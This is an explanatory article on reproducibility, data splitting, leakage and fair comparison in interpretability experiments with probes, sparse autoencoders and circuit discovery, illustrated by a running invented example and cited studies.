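# Reproducibility and pre-registration in interpretability experiments that reuse a pipeline and a fixed data split

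## What a pipeline, a search grid and a data split are in an interpretability experiment

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Interpretability researchers study those mechanisms by experiment, and usually run more than one. A pipeline is the full sequence of steps from input texts to reported score (data, extraction of the model's internal numbers, fitting, selection, scoring). A group with a working pipeline tends to keep it and change one thing at a time.

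*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) applied the same procedure to four sets of sentence pairs, using 37 training snapshots of a small language model. Simple classifiers could separate morally loaded sentences from neutral ones by training step 1,000, but they did not succeed until about step 5,000 on pairs whose moral sense depends on several words together. Because only the sentences differed between the two runs, they must explain the gap.

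Series like this raise concerns about whether anyone can obtain the results again (reproducibility) and whether the researchers fixed their hypotheses and rules before seeing the results (pre-registration). Both depend on choices inside the pipeline.

### Activations, layers and linear probes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation, which the next layer takes as input. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A ten-token sentence therefore yields 320 activations, and the researcher has to choose which ones to examine.

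A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations to read off a property of the input. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, built theirs to separate true statements from false ones. They took the activation $h$ of each statement at one layer, subtracted the average over the training statements to get $\tilde{h}$, and computed

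$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde{h}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means adjusting the weights $w$ until $p$ is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The vector $w$ is then the "truth direction" at that layer.

A good fit on the training statements proves very little, because a linear probe with more weights than training statements can normally fit any labels perfectly, even randomly shuffled ones. Poulis and colleagues had 4,096 weights and 1,116 training statements about cities. The score has to come from statements not used to fit the probe. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, also helps, and its strength is another setting to choose.

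Published studies make these choices in different but defensible ways. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote many of the true/false statements that later work reuses, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". They chose their layer by copying activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a nearly identical false one and finding where this moved the model's answer towards "true". For LLaMA-2-13B, they settled on layer 15, at the closing punctuation mark. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) also worked at a single layer, but picked it by how far apart true and false statements lie relative to their spread. Poulis and colleagues probed every layer and trained on 70% of their statements. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) used 80% for training and compared four types of probe.

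Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe detects correlation, so a high score shows that the activations carry the information, though the model may never use it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds that a raw score has no fixed scale, because the wording of the input may already reveal part of the answer. Garg revisited four influential probing studies with a baseline computed from the input text alone. Some of their claims held, but the text largely explained others.

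### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes raw activations hard to read. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small two-layer network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. The entries in the list are called latents, or features, and researchers hope that each stands for one recognisable concept. The rebuilding loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million latents. When its reconstructions were inserted into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

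A researcher who uses an SAE has to choose its width (the number of latents), its sparsity, its training texts, and how many features to give a probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried SAEs with 16,000 to about a million latents on 113 classification tasks, and gave each probe the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They found no consistent gain over probes and other standard classifiers on raw activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a smaller search, with probes on 1, 20 or 100 features and six regularisation strengths for each. The paper selects the strength by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into five parts and holds out each part in turn.

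Circuit discovery is the search for the parts of a model that produce one behaviour. The researcher picks a task and a set of prompts, and treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections between them. They then intervene on the nodes and edges to find which ones the task depends on. Those nodes and edges form the circuit, but the researcher still has to describe what its parts do and check that description.

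Every step requires a choice. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) lists the search objective, the method of disabling a connection (an edge), the altered prompts used for comparison, the metric, the size cut-off, the prompt wording and the random seed. A specification is one complete set of these choices. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by today's standards, has 32,491 edges in this scheme. The circuits in the study ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, with a median of 200.

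### A running example

The following example is invented, but close to published practice. A researcher has 2,000 short statements, half of them true and half false, and divides them once at random:

- 1,200 training statements, to fit the probes
- 400 validation statements, to choose among the fitted probes
- 400 test statements, to estimate how well the chosen probe does on new statements

The researcher keeps this division for every later experiment, which makes it a fixed split.

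The model has 24 layers, and the researcher wants to try five regularisation strengths at each. Each combination of a layer and a strength is a configuration, and the 24 × 5 = 120 configurations make up the grid. Experiment 1 fits a probe for each configuration on the training statements, scores all 120 probes on the validation statements, then scores the best one on the test statements. Suppose the best probe uses layer 14 and strength 0.1, and gets 372 of 400 validation statements right (93.0%) and 364 of 400 test statements right (91.0%).

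The third part of the split is for evaluating the selected probe. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, explains that each probe's validation score, taken alone, is an unbiased estimate of its performance on new data. The winning probe's score is biased upward because the same validation data were used to select it. This excess is called selection optimism.

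Experiment 2 repeats everything on a second model, which also has 24 layers, so the same list of layers works. The four models that Poulis and colleagues probed have 26, 28, 32 and 42 layers, so a list made for one would have to be adapted for another. Experiment 3 returns to the first model and replaces the raw activations with the features of an SAE at each layer. The researcher fixes the SAE's width and sparsity beforehand, so the grid size stays at 120. The statements, the split, the token position, the selection rule and the measure of accuracy do not change.

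By the end, the researcher has fitted 360 probes on the same 1,200 statements, picked three winners with the same 400, and scored them on the same other 400. Under Seldin's rule, how the researcher uses the data matters, whatever the data are called, so labelling the last 400 "test" does not protect them. If the researcher decides to try SAE features because of the 91.0% result in experiment 1, the test statements have influenced the design of experiment 3, which is called adaptive reuse.

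Careful studies also use test scores for selection. Kantamneni and colleagues warn against picking the best of many SAEs by its test score, but they narrowed down their own candidates using test scores averaged across all the datasets. Any resulting bias would have favored the SAEs, which still performed worse, so it does little to weaken their conclusion.

### Four questions about one result

Reproducibility and replicability are not defined consistently. According to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023), the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) uses reproducibility to mean that a different team gets the result with the same experimental setup, and replicability to mean that a different team gets it with a different setup. For the US National Academies, reproducibility involves the original data and code, while replicability involves new data and similar methods.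 *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023) reports that the meanings of the two terms were swapped relative to earlier ACM definitions.

Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, offer a cleaner scheme based on whether the data and the analysis are the same or different. The first three rows below follow it. Pineau and colleagues call a result generalisable if it holds when both the data and the analysis change. Pre-registration is about timing, so it falls outside their scheme.

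| Question | Data | Analysis | Check on experiment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | same | same | Rerun the code. Does 91.0% come back? |
| Replication | new | same | Collect new statements of the same kind. Does the probe still separate true from false? |
| Robustness | same | another defensible one | Read the activation at the last word instead of the full stop. Does the finding hold? |
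| Pre-registration | any | fixed in advance | Is there a dated record of the grid and the selection rule from before anyone saw a score? |

A new split of the same 2,000 statements doesn't fit neatly into one row of the table. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) uses the term "statistical replicability" for both a new split and a change of random seed. Here a new split counts as robustness, because it adds no new data.

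van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, describe pre-registration as specifying what you will do, and what you expect to find, before you carry out the study. Among the things they would have researchers write down are the parameter settings and the training, validation and test split. The record separates two kinds of analysis. An analysis is confirmatory if the researcher fixed its rule before seeing its result, and exploratory if the researcher chose it while looking at the data.

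A result can pass any one of these checks and fail another. Suppose that 160 of the 400 test statements are accidental copies of training statements, and that the probe gets all 160 right. An overall accuracy of 91.0% then means it got 204 of the other 240 right, which is 85%. Anyone who reruns the code will get 91.0% again because the copies are still there, but accuracy on new statements will be near 85%. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) notes that rerunning the same code on the same data makes the same result more likely, even if it is wrong. A result can also fail a strict test of reproducibility when the finding still holds. For example, a different graphics card may change the probe's answer on one borderline statement and lower its accuracy from 91.0% to 90.75%.

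Whether a finding replicates depends on how the researcher worded it. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities, and from layer 4 onwards the probes were nearly perfect on held-out statements of the same kind. On negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"), the probes from layers 4 to 10 marked almost every true statement as false and almost every false statement as true. If the winner of experiment 1 had come from one of these layers, its result would have replicated on new plain statements but failed on negated ones. That failure would refute the claim "The model represents truth at this layer" but not the narrower claim "This probe separates true from false statements about cities in plain form".

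A result can fail to be robust even when everything else has gone well. *Truth is Universal* explained the trouble with negation by proposing that truth occupies two directions in activation space, a general one that works for any sentence form and one that reverses when the sentence is negated. Poulis and colleagues found the two about equally strong at layer 12, where the earlier study had looked. But the reversing direction dominated at layer 7, and the general one dominated by the middle layers. They conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing, and that a single-layer study could not have shown this.

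Pre-registration does not help here either. Mahale ran 15,840 pre-registered specifications of circuit discovery on one model and one task, and turned each resulting circuit into a short standard statement about how the model works. Of the 7,561 specifications that yielded a statement, 41.1% led to the statement that the behaviour is mainly in the early layers. The next most common statement, at 28.5%, was that it is in the late layers. Two analysts could therefore each pre-register one specification, follow it exactly and publish contradictory confirmatory results.

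An exploratory result may be true. If the researcher looks through the errors of experiment 1 and notices that most of them concern small countries, that pattern may well appear again in new statements. But it remains a hypothesis until someone chooses a rule for testing it and then applies the rule to data that were not used to find it.

Keeping the statements, the split, the grid and the selection rule fixed lets the researcher compare experiments 1, 2 and 3 without a change of method explaining the difference. But each time the researcher reuses the same 800 validation and test statements, the scores on them become a less reliable guide to scores on new statements.

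## Dividing the data once for a whole series of experiments

In the running example, 360 probes depend on one random split of 2,000 statements. If that split is faulty, all three experiments share the fault, and comparing them with one another will not expose it. If the researcher fixes the split late, they also have to run everything again, because scores from the old and new splits are not comparable.

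### Keep related statements together

Splitting statements at random assumes they are unrelated, which is rarely true of statements written for probing. Suppose the researcher wrote the 2,000 statements from 400 templates, five from each. One template might be "The city of [city] is in Peru", used with five different cities. If the researcher assigns individual statements at random, with 60% going to training, the probability that a test statement shares its template with at least one training statement is $1 - 0.4^4 \approx 0.97$.

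Leakage between related items can raise or lower a probe's score. A probe could learn to recognise templates without learning anything about truth. It would give each test statement the most common label among the training statements from the same template, and pick at random when there is a tie. If each template has either five true statements or five false ones, this probe scores about 99% on the random split and 50% on new templates. If each template has three statements of one kind and two of the other, it scores about 36% on the random split, because removing a statement for testing shifts the balance of the rest towards the opposite label.

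Both things happened in one project. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, corrects an earlier version of the same paper. The task was to tell, from a language model's activations, which of two replies to a request a person had preferred. One probe read the difference $\Delta$ between the activations for the two replies, and the data contained every pair twice, as $\Delta$ and as $-\Delta$ with the opposite label. For a linear probe without a constant term,

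$$w \cdot (-\Delta) = -(w \cdot \Delta),$$

so a probe that gets one row right in training will get its mirror image right in the test. It scored 84.5%. Once Kirin had split the data by pair, and had also repaired a fault that cut off the ends of long conversations, it scored 61.5%.

Kirin's other probe read one reply at a time. For 74% of its test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training data, with the same conversation and the opposite label. This probe scored 21.75%, far below chance, and the earlier version presented that score as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies. When the data was split by pair, the probe scored 54.9%.

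The same leak can spoil the choice of a layer. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on question-answering examples that come in two versions, one with a passage that contradicts the usual answer and one without. At layer 8, accuracy on held-out data was 24.4% when Yen split by row and 56% when Yen kept both versions of each example on the same side of the split. Yen concludes that accuracy under a leaky split is no basis for selecting a layer. This matters for the running example, which uses its validation statements to select a layer.

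Leakage can also change which method scores best. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compares detectors of false answers on questions about scientists. It reports AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive item above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). When no scientist appeared on both sides of the split, a perturbation method scored 0.824 on activations from the model Mistral and a small neural network scored 0.681. When questions were split at random, the scores were 0.846 and 0.867, so the network did better. *RAPTOR* (2026) also finds that splitting by subject or by city, instead of by row, can substantially change how probing methods compare. A series meant to compare methods, as experiments 1 and 3 do, therefore can't assume that leakage raises every method's score by the same amount.

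Kirin checks a split for leakage by counting the groups that have members on both sides, and accepts only a count of zero. This is more direct than running both a leaky and a clean split and comparing total scores, which can miss leakage. In *The Neighbour's Label* (2026), the task is to predict the next move in a dialogue, and the leaky split puts turns from one dialogue on both sides. This helped on some turns and hurt on others, and a nearest-neighbour classifier's total score fell on two of the dialogue collections. A total that barely changes could therefore be the sum of two large effects of opposite sign. Kirin's companion paper, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), runs the group count in code, after an earlier version had let rows built from the same source item cross the split.

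The choice of group depends on the claim. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) builds its prompts from 340 contexts and eight pairs of marker words, such as "man" and "woman". The paper keeps all prompts from a context, including both members of each pair, on one side of the split. The marker words still recur on both sides, so a good score supports a claim about new contexts but provides little evidence about new markers. In the running example, if the data is split by template, "Peru" can appear in both training and test statements through different templates. Claiming that the probe works for unfamiliar countries requires grouping by country, which produces fewer, larger groups.

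Exact copies, such as the 160 that the previous section supposed were in the test part, are the extreme case of related items. Comparing texts will catch those, but the researcher should compare activations as well. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), probes scored a near-perfect AUROC even in control conditions built to contain nothing to find, because matching activation vectors, some identical to the last bit, were on both sides of the split. Different texts can also become identical before they reach the model. Kirin found 649 of 8,000 held-out pairs whose two inputs matched token for token, 615 of them because the length limit had removed the only part that differed. The researcher should remove duplicates before splitting the data. Near-copies worth keeping can go into one group, which is how the fine-tuning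 study repaired its cross-validation.

### Balance the labels

Stratified splitting gives each part the same share of true statements, because the researcher divides the true and false statements separately, in the same proportions. Keeping groups together does not guarantee this.

A purely random split of a small dataset can leave the labels unbalanced in both parts. Suppose a dataset has 50 true and 50 false statements, and 80 are chosen at random for training. If 42 of the 80 are true and 38 false, the test part has 8 true and 12 false. A probe that has learned only which label is more common in training answers "true" every time and scores 8 out of 20, or 40%. Because the full dataset is balanced, the label that is more common in training is less common in the test part, so such a probe can never score above 50%. About 45% of random splits of this size are at least as uneven as this one.

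This puzzle came up on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a post whose author also co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*. (The XOR of two features is true when exactly one of them is.) The author had trained probes on 80% of a set of city statements and their negations, and tested them on the rest. When he repeated this on a network with shuffled weights, some probes scored well below 50%, and readers asked how a probe could do worse than guessing. The explanation that emerged was a local version of the 42-and-38 problem. If half of the statements about India are true, and the training part happens to get more of the true ones, a probe may learn to associate "India" with true, and the India statements left for testing are then mostly false. Stratifying by label over the whole dataset would not have prevented this, because the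 labels can balance overall without balancing among the India statements. Putting all the India statements in the same part, either training or test, would have prevented it.

Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, prove a general form of the result. Leave-one-out cross-validation tests on one item at a time and trains on all the others. If $N$ labels, coded 0 and 1, have mean $\mu$, then removing item $j$ with label $y_j$ leaves a training mean of

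$$\mu_{-j} = \frac{\mu N - y_j}{N-1}.$$

With 50 true and 50 false statements, holding out one statement leaves 49 with its label and 50 with the opposite label, so the correct answer is always the minority label in the training set. A classifier that always predicts the majority label therefore scores 0%, as *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* points out. Real classifiers are also affected, though less severely. On random data, where AUROC should average 0.5, Austin and colleagues got 0.23 from regularised logistic regression, the usual form of a linear probe, and 0.48 from random forests. They also found that the bias can make stronger regularisation look worse, so it may distort the choice among the five strengths in the grid as well as the reported score.

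Exact stratification removed the effect in their simulations, but approximate stratification did not. When they left out five items at a time from data with 10% positives, no division could match the overall balance, and AUROC stayed below 0.45. Their remedy for such cases is to drop one random training item with the opposite label to the held-out one, which keeps the training mean constant. The problem shrinks as the parts get larger. In a random 400 of the 2,000 statements, the number of true ones has a standard deviation of about 9, or roughly two percentage points.

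Data made of contrast pairs, each with one true and one false member, need no separate balancing step, because any split that keeps pairs together is balanced. Other data have to be balanced deliberately. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, probed 11 models for whether an answer is correct, using stratified splits and folds that kept all answers to a question together. In the running example, suppose that half of the 400 templates have three true statements and two false ones, and the other half have two true and three false. The researcher takes 120 templates of each type for training, 40 of each for validation and 40 of each for testing. The three parts still contain 1,200, 400 and 400 statements, exactly half the statements in each part are true, and no template appears in more than one part.

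### Decide how large the test part must be

If a probe's accuracy on new statements is $p$ and the test part holds $n$ independent statements, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p = 0.80$ and $n = 400$, the standard error is 0.02, so a 95% interval runs from about 76% to 84%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many statements. With 8,000 held-out pairs, Kirin's interval around 61.5% was still about two points wide.

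Statements from one template are not independent. A probe that handles one sentence about Peru will probably handle the next. The within-template correlation $\rho$ measures this: it is 0 if success on one statement carries no information about the others, and 1 if all of them succeed or fail together. With $m$ statements per template, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect,

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

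With five statements per template and a correlation of 0.3 between statements from the same template, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2$. The 400 statements then carry as much information as $400/2.2 \approx 182$ independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.02 to nearly 0.03.

Adding more statements from the same templates helps little. Ten statements from each of the 80 test templates would make 800, equivalent to about 216 independent statements. The same total drawn from 160 templates, with five statements each, would be equivalent to about 364. A researcher who can write only a fixed amount should therefore write new templates.

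$\rho$ isn't known in advance, but an earlier dataset or the validation statements can give a rough value. Once there are results, the bootstrap makes $\rho$ unnecessary. It resamples the test data many times with replacement and records how much the score varies. It has to resample whole groups, so *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* resamples questions instead of answers. When the groups are tiny, the correction hardly matters. Yen had 67 positive items from 63 people, and the interval for one AUROC was 0.866 to 0.939 with grouping and 0.863 to 0.940 without.

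For simplicity, the running example treats its 400 test statements as independent from here on. With real templates, error bars computed this way would be too narrow.

### Reserve sealed sets and store the assignment

A sealed set is test data that nobody reads or scores until the analysis plan is frozen. The 400 test statements are no longer sealed after experiment 1, so a researcher who expects to confirm a later hypothesis needs other data, and the time to decide how much is at the start of the series. One set for each planned confirmatory experiment is a reasonable minimum, because a set can't be resealed once opened. Two more sets of 400 statements would require 160 more templates. Taking the two sets from the 1,200 training statements instead would leave 400 for training.

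Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used this arrangement in a study outside interpretability, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They tested whether language models notice facts missing from AI-written medical notes, and used an automatic search to improve the prompts. They divided all the data by consultation, which several notes may share. They ran an exploratory search on 22 consultations, which they kept out of the evaluation data. The evaluation data contained 112 other consultations. They used 65 for the main search and had committed the remaining 47 as a held-out set before it began. Their significance tests on the detectors also use the consultation as the unit.

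There is a case for writing sealed sets separately instead of drawing them from the same pool as the training data. *We Need To Talk About Random Splits* argues that random splits give over-optimistic estimates in language processing, and that even deliberately difficult splits often underestimate the error on newly collected text of the same kind. It recommends several independent test sets. Results on separately written sets are harder to interpret, though, because if a probe does worse on the new statements, the new author's habits may be the reason.

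Public items make poor sealed data because the model may have been trained on them. The researcher has also probably read results obtained on them, so the hypothesis may be partly based on those results. Cho and colleagues looked for signs that a model had been trained on TruthfulQA, a public set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They compared 200 generated answers with the reference answers and found no exact matches and 13 partial ones. This is mildly reassuring, but a model can be trained on a text without reproducing it. Researchers can still use public items for training and validation, where comparison with earlier work is useful.

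The researcher then has to record which part of the split each item belongs to. Many scripts save only a seed, the number that starts the random generator. The same seed gives the same split only if the rows, their order and the shuffling software are all unchanged. Deleting one duplicate can move hundreds of statements to different parts, including some from test to training. Regenerating the data carries the same risk. Yen lost the intermediate files of an earlier run, and the regenerated version had 67 positive items instead of 64.

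A hash function avoids the dependence on order. It turns an identifier such as "template-0173" into a number that looks random but is always the same. The researcher can take the last two digits and send 00–59 to training, 60–79 to validation and 80–99 to testing. New templates can then be added without moving the old ones. The hash needs to use the template's identifier, because hashing each statement would scatter a template's five statements across the parts again. The sizes would be only approximate, with 400 statements in the test part, give or take about 40, and the labels would not balance exactly.

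A stored list is better for a series of this size. The researcher sorts the templates of each type by their hash and takes the first 120 for training, the next 40 for validation and the last 40 for testing. The researcher then saves a file that lists every statement's identifier, template and part. Each later experiment reads that file and stops with an error if an identifier is missing or a template appears in two parts. The file also has entries for the sealed sets, but the researcher keeps their texts and labels in a separate place that the ordinary scripts never load.

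## Holding the pipeline fixed so that results can be compared

The stored file keeps the split the same in every experiment. Everything else in the pipeline, apart from the one thing under study, has to stay the same too, because if several things change at once, nobody can tell which of them affected the results.

### Two explanations of one kind of network

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of two groups that studied the same behaviour in a small neural network and published contradictory explanations of it. A third group then found both partly right. Lan and colleagues say the first two studies can't be compared because of their methods.

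The behaviour was combining permutations of five items. The network receives two of the 120 possible permutations and predicts the single permutation that results from applying one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network represents each permutation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, concluded that it sorts permutations into sets called cosets, such as all those that put a given item in a given position, and identifies the answer by the sets that contain it.

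Stander and colleagues describe their experimental setup as identical to the earlier one, so training does not explain the disagreement. The two groups analysed the trained networks differently. Both used ablation, which means deleting part of a network to see whether its performance suffers, but they deleted different parts.

| Choice | Chughtai and colleagues | Stander and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
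| Networks | One in depth, then 50 more runs of the same task and four runs on each of seven tasks | 128 networks for five items, 100 for six |
| Reading a neuron | As a combination of matrix entries | Directly, as one value per permutation |
| Main measure | Share of the variation that the matrices account for | How little a neuron varies within a coset |
| Ablation | Delete directions in the weights and activations | Delete whole neurons |
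| Extra tests | Replace neurons with the predicted matrix entries | Swap the two inputs' weights, flip signs, replace the activation function |

Each group's main measure suited its own explanation and gave a high figure. Chughtai and colleagues accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores with two patterns that their matrices predict. Stander and colleagues found that over 99.2% of neurons met the threshold for coset structure. But they also showed that counting shared cosets would produce much the same output pattern, so that pattern is not evidence for one explanation over the other. They looked for the matrix multiplication itself and found it only in the simplest case, where the "matrix" is a single number.

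Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks on the five-item task and found the neuron patterns from both earlier studies in all of them. They argue that those studies described individual neurons correctly but did not establish how the neurons combine. To compare explanations, they turned each into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a given network, ideally in less time than testing every input. This minimum was 0% for every network under the coset explanation, and at least 95% for 45 of the 100 under their own, which draws on both earlier explanations.

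This test applies the same standard to each explanation, on the same networks. It still depends on how well someone translates an informal explanation into a program, and Wu and colleagues accept that a guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against the coset explanation. They also repeated the coset study's interventions on a network where the coset explanation could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. Passing those interventions therefore did little to confirm the explanation, although failing them could have refuted it.

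The two studies shared a training setup, but this was not enough to make them comparable. The analysis is also part of the pipeline, and for most of the dispute nobody had applied the same analysis to both explanations.

### Comparing two probes on the same statements

Suppose the researcher in the running example extends the series to two smaller models. On the 400 test statements, the probe for one model gets 320 right (0.80) and the probe for the other gets 332 right (0.83). If $A$ and $B$ are the two measured accuracies, the variance of their difference is

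$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

If the researcher had tested each probe on its own random sample of statements, the covariance would be zero. On shared statements it is usually positive, because a statement about an obscure town tends to be hard for both probes. A test set with many such statements lowers both scores, so the difference between them changes less than either score does.

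The size of the covariance depends on how often the probes are right together. Suppose the counts are as follows.

| | Second probe right | Second probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First probe right** | 304 | 16 |
| **First probe wrong** | 28 | 52 |

With separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{400} + \frac{0.83 \times 0.17}{400}} \approx 0.027.$$

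For the paired comparison, score each statement +1 if only the second probe gets it right, −1 if only the first does, and 0 otherwise. The mean of these scores is $(28-16)/400 = 0.03$, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(28+16)/400 - 0.03^2}{400}} \approx 0.0165.$$

To reach the same precision with separate samples, the researcher would need about 1,100 statements for each probe.

McNemar's test uses the same counts. It ignores the 356 statements on which the probes are both right or both wrong, since these favour neither. If the probes were equally accurate, each of the other 44 statements would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

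$$z = \frac{28-16}{\sqrt{28+16}} \approx 1.81,$$

against $0.03/0.027 \approx 1.09$ for separate samples (using the unrounded standard error). The usual 5% level requires 1.96, so neither result reaches it. Pairing has made the comparison sharper, but the researcher still can't claim that the second probe is better. The paired 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 6.2 percentage points.

This result depends on which statements each probe answers correctly, as well as on the two accuracies. If only the second probe were right on 16 statements and only the first on 4, the accuracies would still be 0.80 and 0.83, but $z$ would be 2.68. If the probes made their errors independently, only the second would be right on about 66 statements and only the first on about 54, and $z$ would fall to about 1.1, no better than with separate samples. The researcher should therefore save every probe's answer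 to every test statement, along with the totals. When several statements share a template, the bootstrap described earlier also works for a difference, provided that each resampled template includes both probes' answers.

Pairing removes only effects that both scores share, so it does not correct for a leaky split that favours one method. The standard error of 0.0165 measures only the uncertainty from the choice of test statements. Both probes learned from the same set of 1,200 training statements, and a different set might have given a different gap.

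### Giving each method the same search

Experiment 1 tried 120 configurations. Suppose a rival method gets only 5, perhaps because it is slow or because the researcher copied a few settings from the paper that introduced it. Luck will inflate the best of 120 validation scores more than the best of 5 (selection optimism), but testing on new statements reveals the inflation. The larger search is also more likely to find a configuration that is actually good, and new test data doesn't correct for this advantage.

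Suppose the two methods are equally good. For each, one configuration in ten has an accuracy of 0.83 on new statements, and the rest have 0.80. Five configurations chosen at random include a good one with probability

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41,$$

while 120 almost certainly do. Even if the validation scores always pick out a good configuration when there is one, the rival will come out three points behind in 59% of such comparisons. The researcher would be measuring the effort spent on each method.

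Giving both methods 120 tries removes this advantage. If the rival is too slow for that, the researcher can report each method's best result after 5 tries, and again after as many tries as are practical for the rival. The count has to include tries made before the official experiment, because a grid that looks modest may come from months of informal searching with the older method.

### Equal grids are not equal tuning

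A grid of regularisation strengths chosen for one method may not suit another, even when both methods search the whole grid. Suppose the grid is 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, the penalty grows with the square of the weights, and 0.1 works best on raw activations. If the SAE features in experiment 3 are ten times larger, a probe can give the same answers with weights a tenth of the size, so the penalty is a hundred times smaller. Regularising the probe as strongly as before then takes a strength of 10, the largest value in the grid. If the features are twenty times larger, it takes a strength of 40, which is outside the grid. Scaling both kinds of input to the same spread before fitting removes this mismatch, though there may be others.

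When the best configuration is at the edge of the grid, it may be a sign of this kind of problem, because the score could still be rising where the grid stops. If SAE features do best at the highest strength, 10, the researcher should add strengths 100 and 1,000 for both SAE features and raw activations, which gives each method 24 × 7 = 168 configurations. The researcher should make that decision from validation scores, before looking at the test result. A best result at layer 24 of a 24-layer model is also at the edge, but that isn't a fault of the grid because there are no more layers to try.

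Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) ran into several of these limits in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They tested whether a refusal direction found in one model would work in another, the target. A model's refusal direction is the difference between its average activations on harmful and on harmless requests, and adding it to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests too. They fitted a regression, which they call a map, from the first model's activations to the target's and used it to transfer the direction. They then measured the transferred direction's effect as a percentage of the effect of the target's own direction. They used 11 models, which give 110 ordered pairs.

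Before any transfer experiment, Armstrong and colleagues chose to add the direction halfway through each model's layers. In Qwen2.5-72B, the model's own direction produced no refusals there at any of five strengths. It also produced none a quarter of the way through, but 100% refusals at three quarters, the deepest position in the sweep. In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate was 100% at the halfway point and at most 6% at three quarters. No single depth worked for both models, so they used three quarters for Qwen2.5-72B and kept the halfway point for every other target. The Qwen2.5-72B setting applied to its own direction, the carried directions and the random controls, and every comparison within a target uses the same depth.

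They also set the strength using the target's own direction, taking the lowest of five strengths at which it made the model refuse half of the harmless requests, and then tested every other direction at that strength. Directions carried through a map fitted on ordinary questions recovered 54% of the native effect. When the map's training data also included harmful and harmless requests, recovery was 102%. Averaging over the whole range of strengths instead, for one random seed, gave 67% and 95%. The second map did better either way, but its lead fell from 48 points to 28. Tuning the strength on the reference method therefore had a large effect on the measured gap between the two maps.

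Methods also differ in how many settings they have. The ordinary map was linear and had one setting, a penalty with 11 possible values. Armstrong and colleagues compared it with a curved (kernel) map, which had 55 configurations because it combined the same 11 penalties with 5 widths. Limiting the kernel map to 11 configurations would have meant searching its penalties more coarsely, so neither matching the number of configurations nor matching the penalties would have been neutral. The imbalance does not harm the conclusion here, because the kernel map had five times as many tries and still recovered 54% of refusal, the same as the linear map.

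### Changing the pipeline partway through

Results from a faulty pipeline are wrong even if they can be compared with each other. A researcher should change the pipeline after finding a leak or a programming error, when a setting has no equivalent in the next model, or when scores are so close to 100% that the methods can't be told apart. A disappointing result from the newest experiment is a bad reason to change it, because the researcher would not have looked for a change if the result had been good.

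In a bridging run, the researcher reruns an old condition under a changed pipeline so that the old results can be compared with the new ones. Suppose experiment 1 scores 91.0% on one model, with activations read at the full stop. The researcher then starts reading activations at the last word, and experiment 2 scores 94.0% on a second model. Both the model and the token changed, so the three-point gap cannot be attributed to either alone. Rerunning experiment 1 at the last word gives 93.5%, so the token change accounts for 2.5 points and the models differ by only half a point under the new pipeline.

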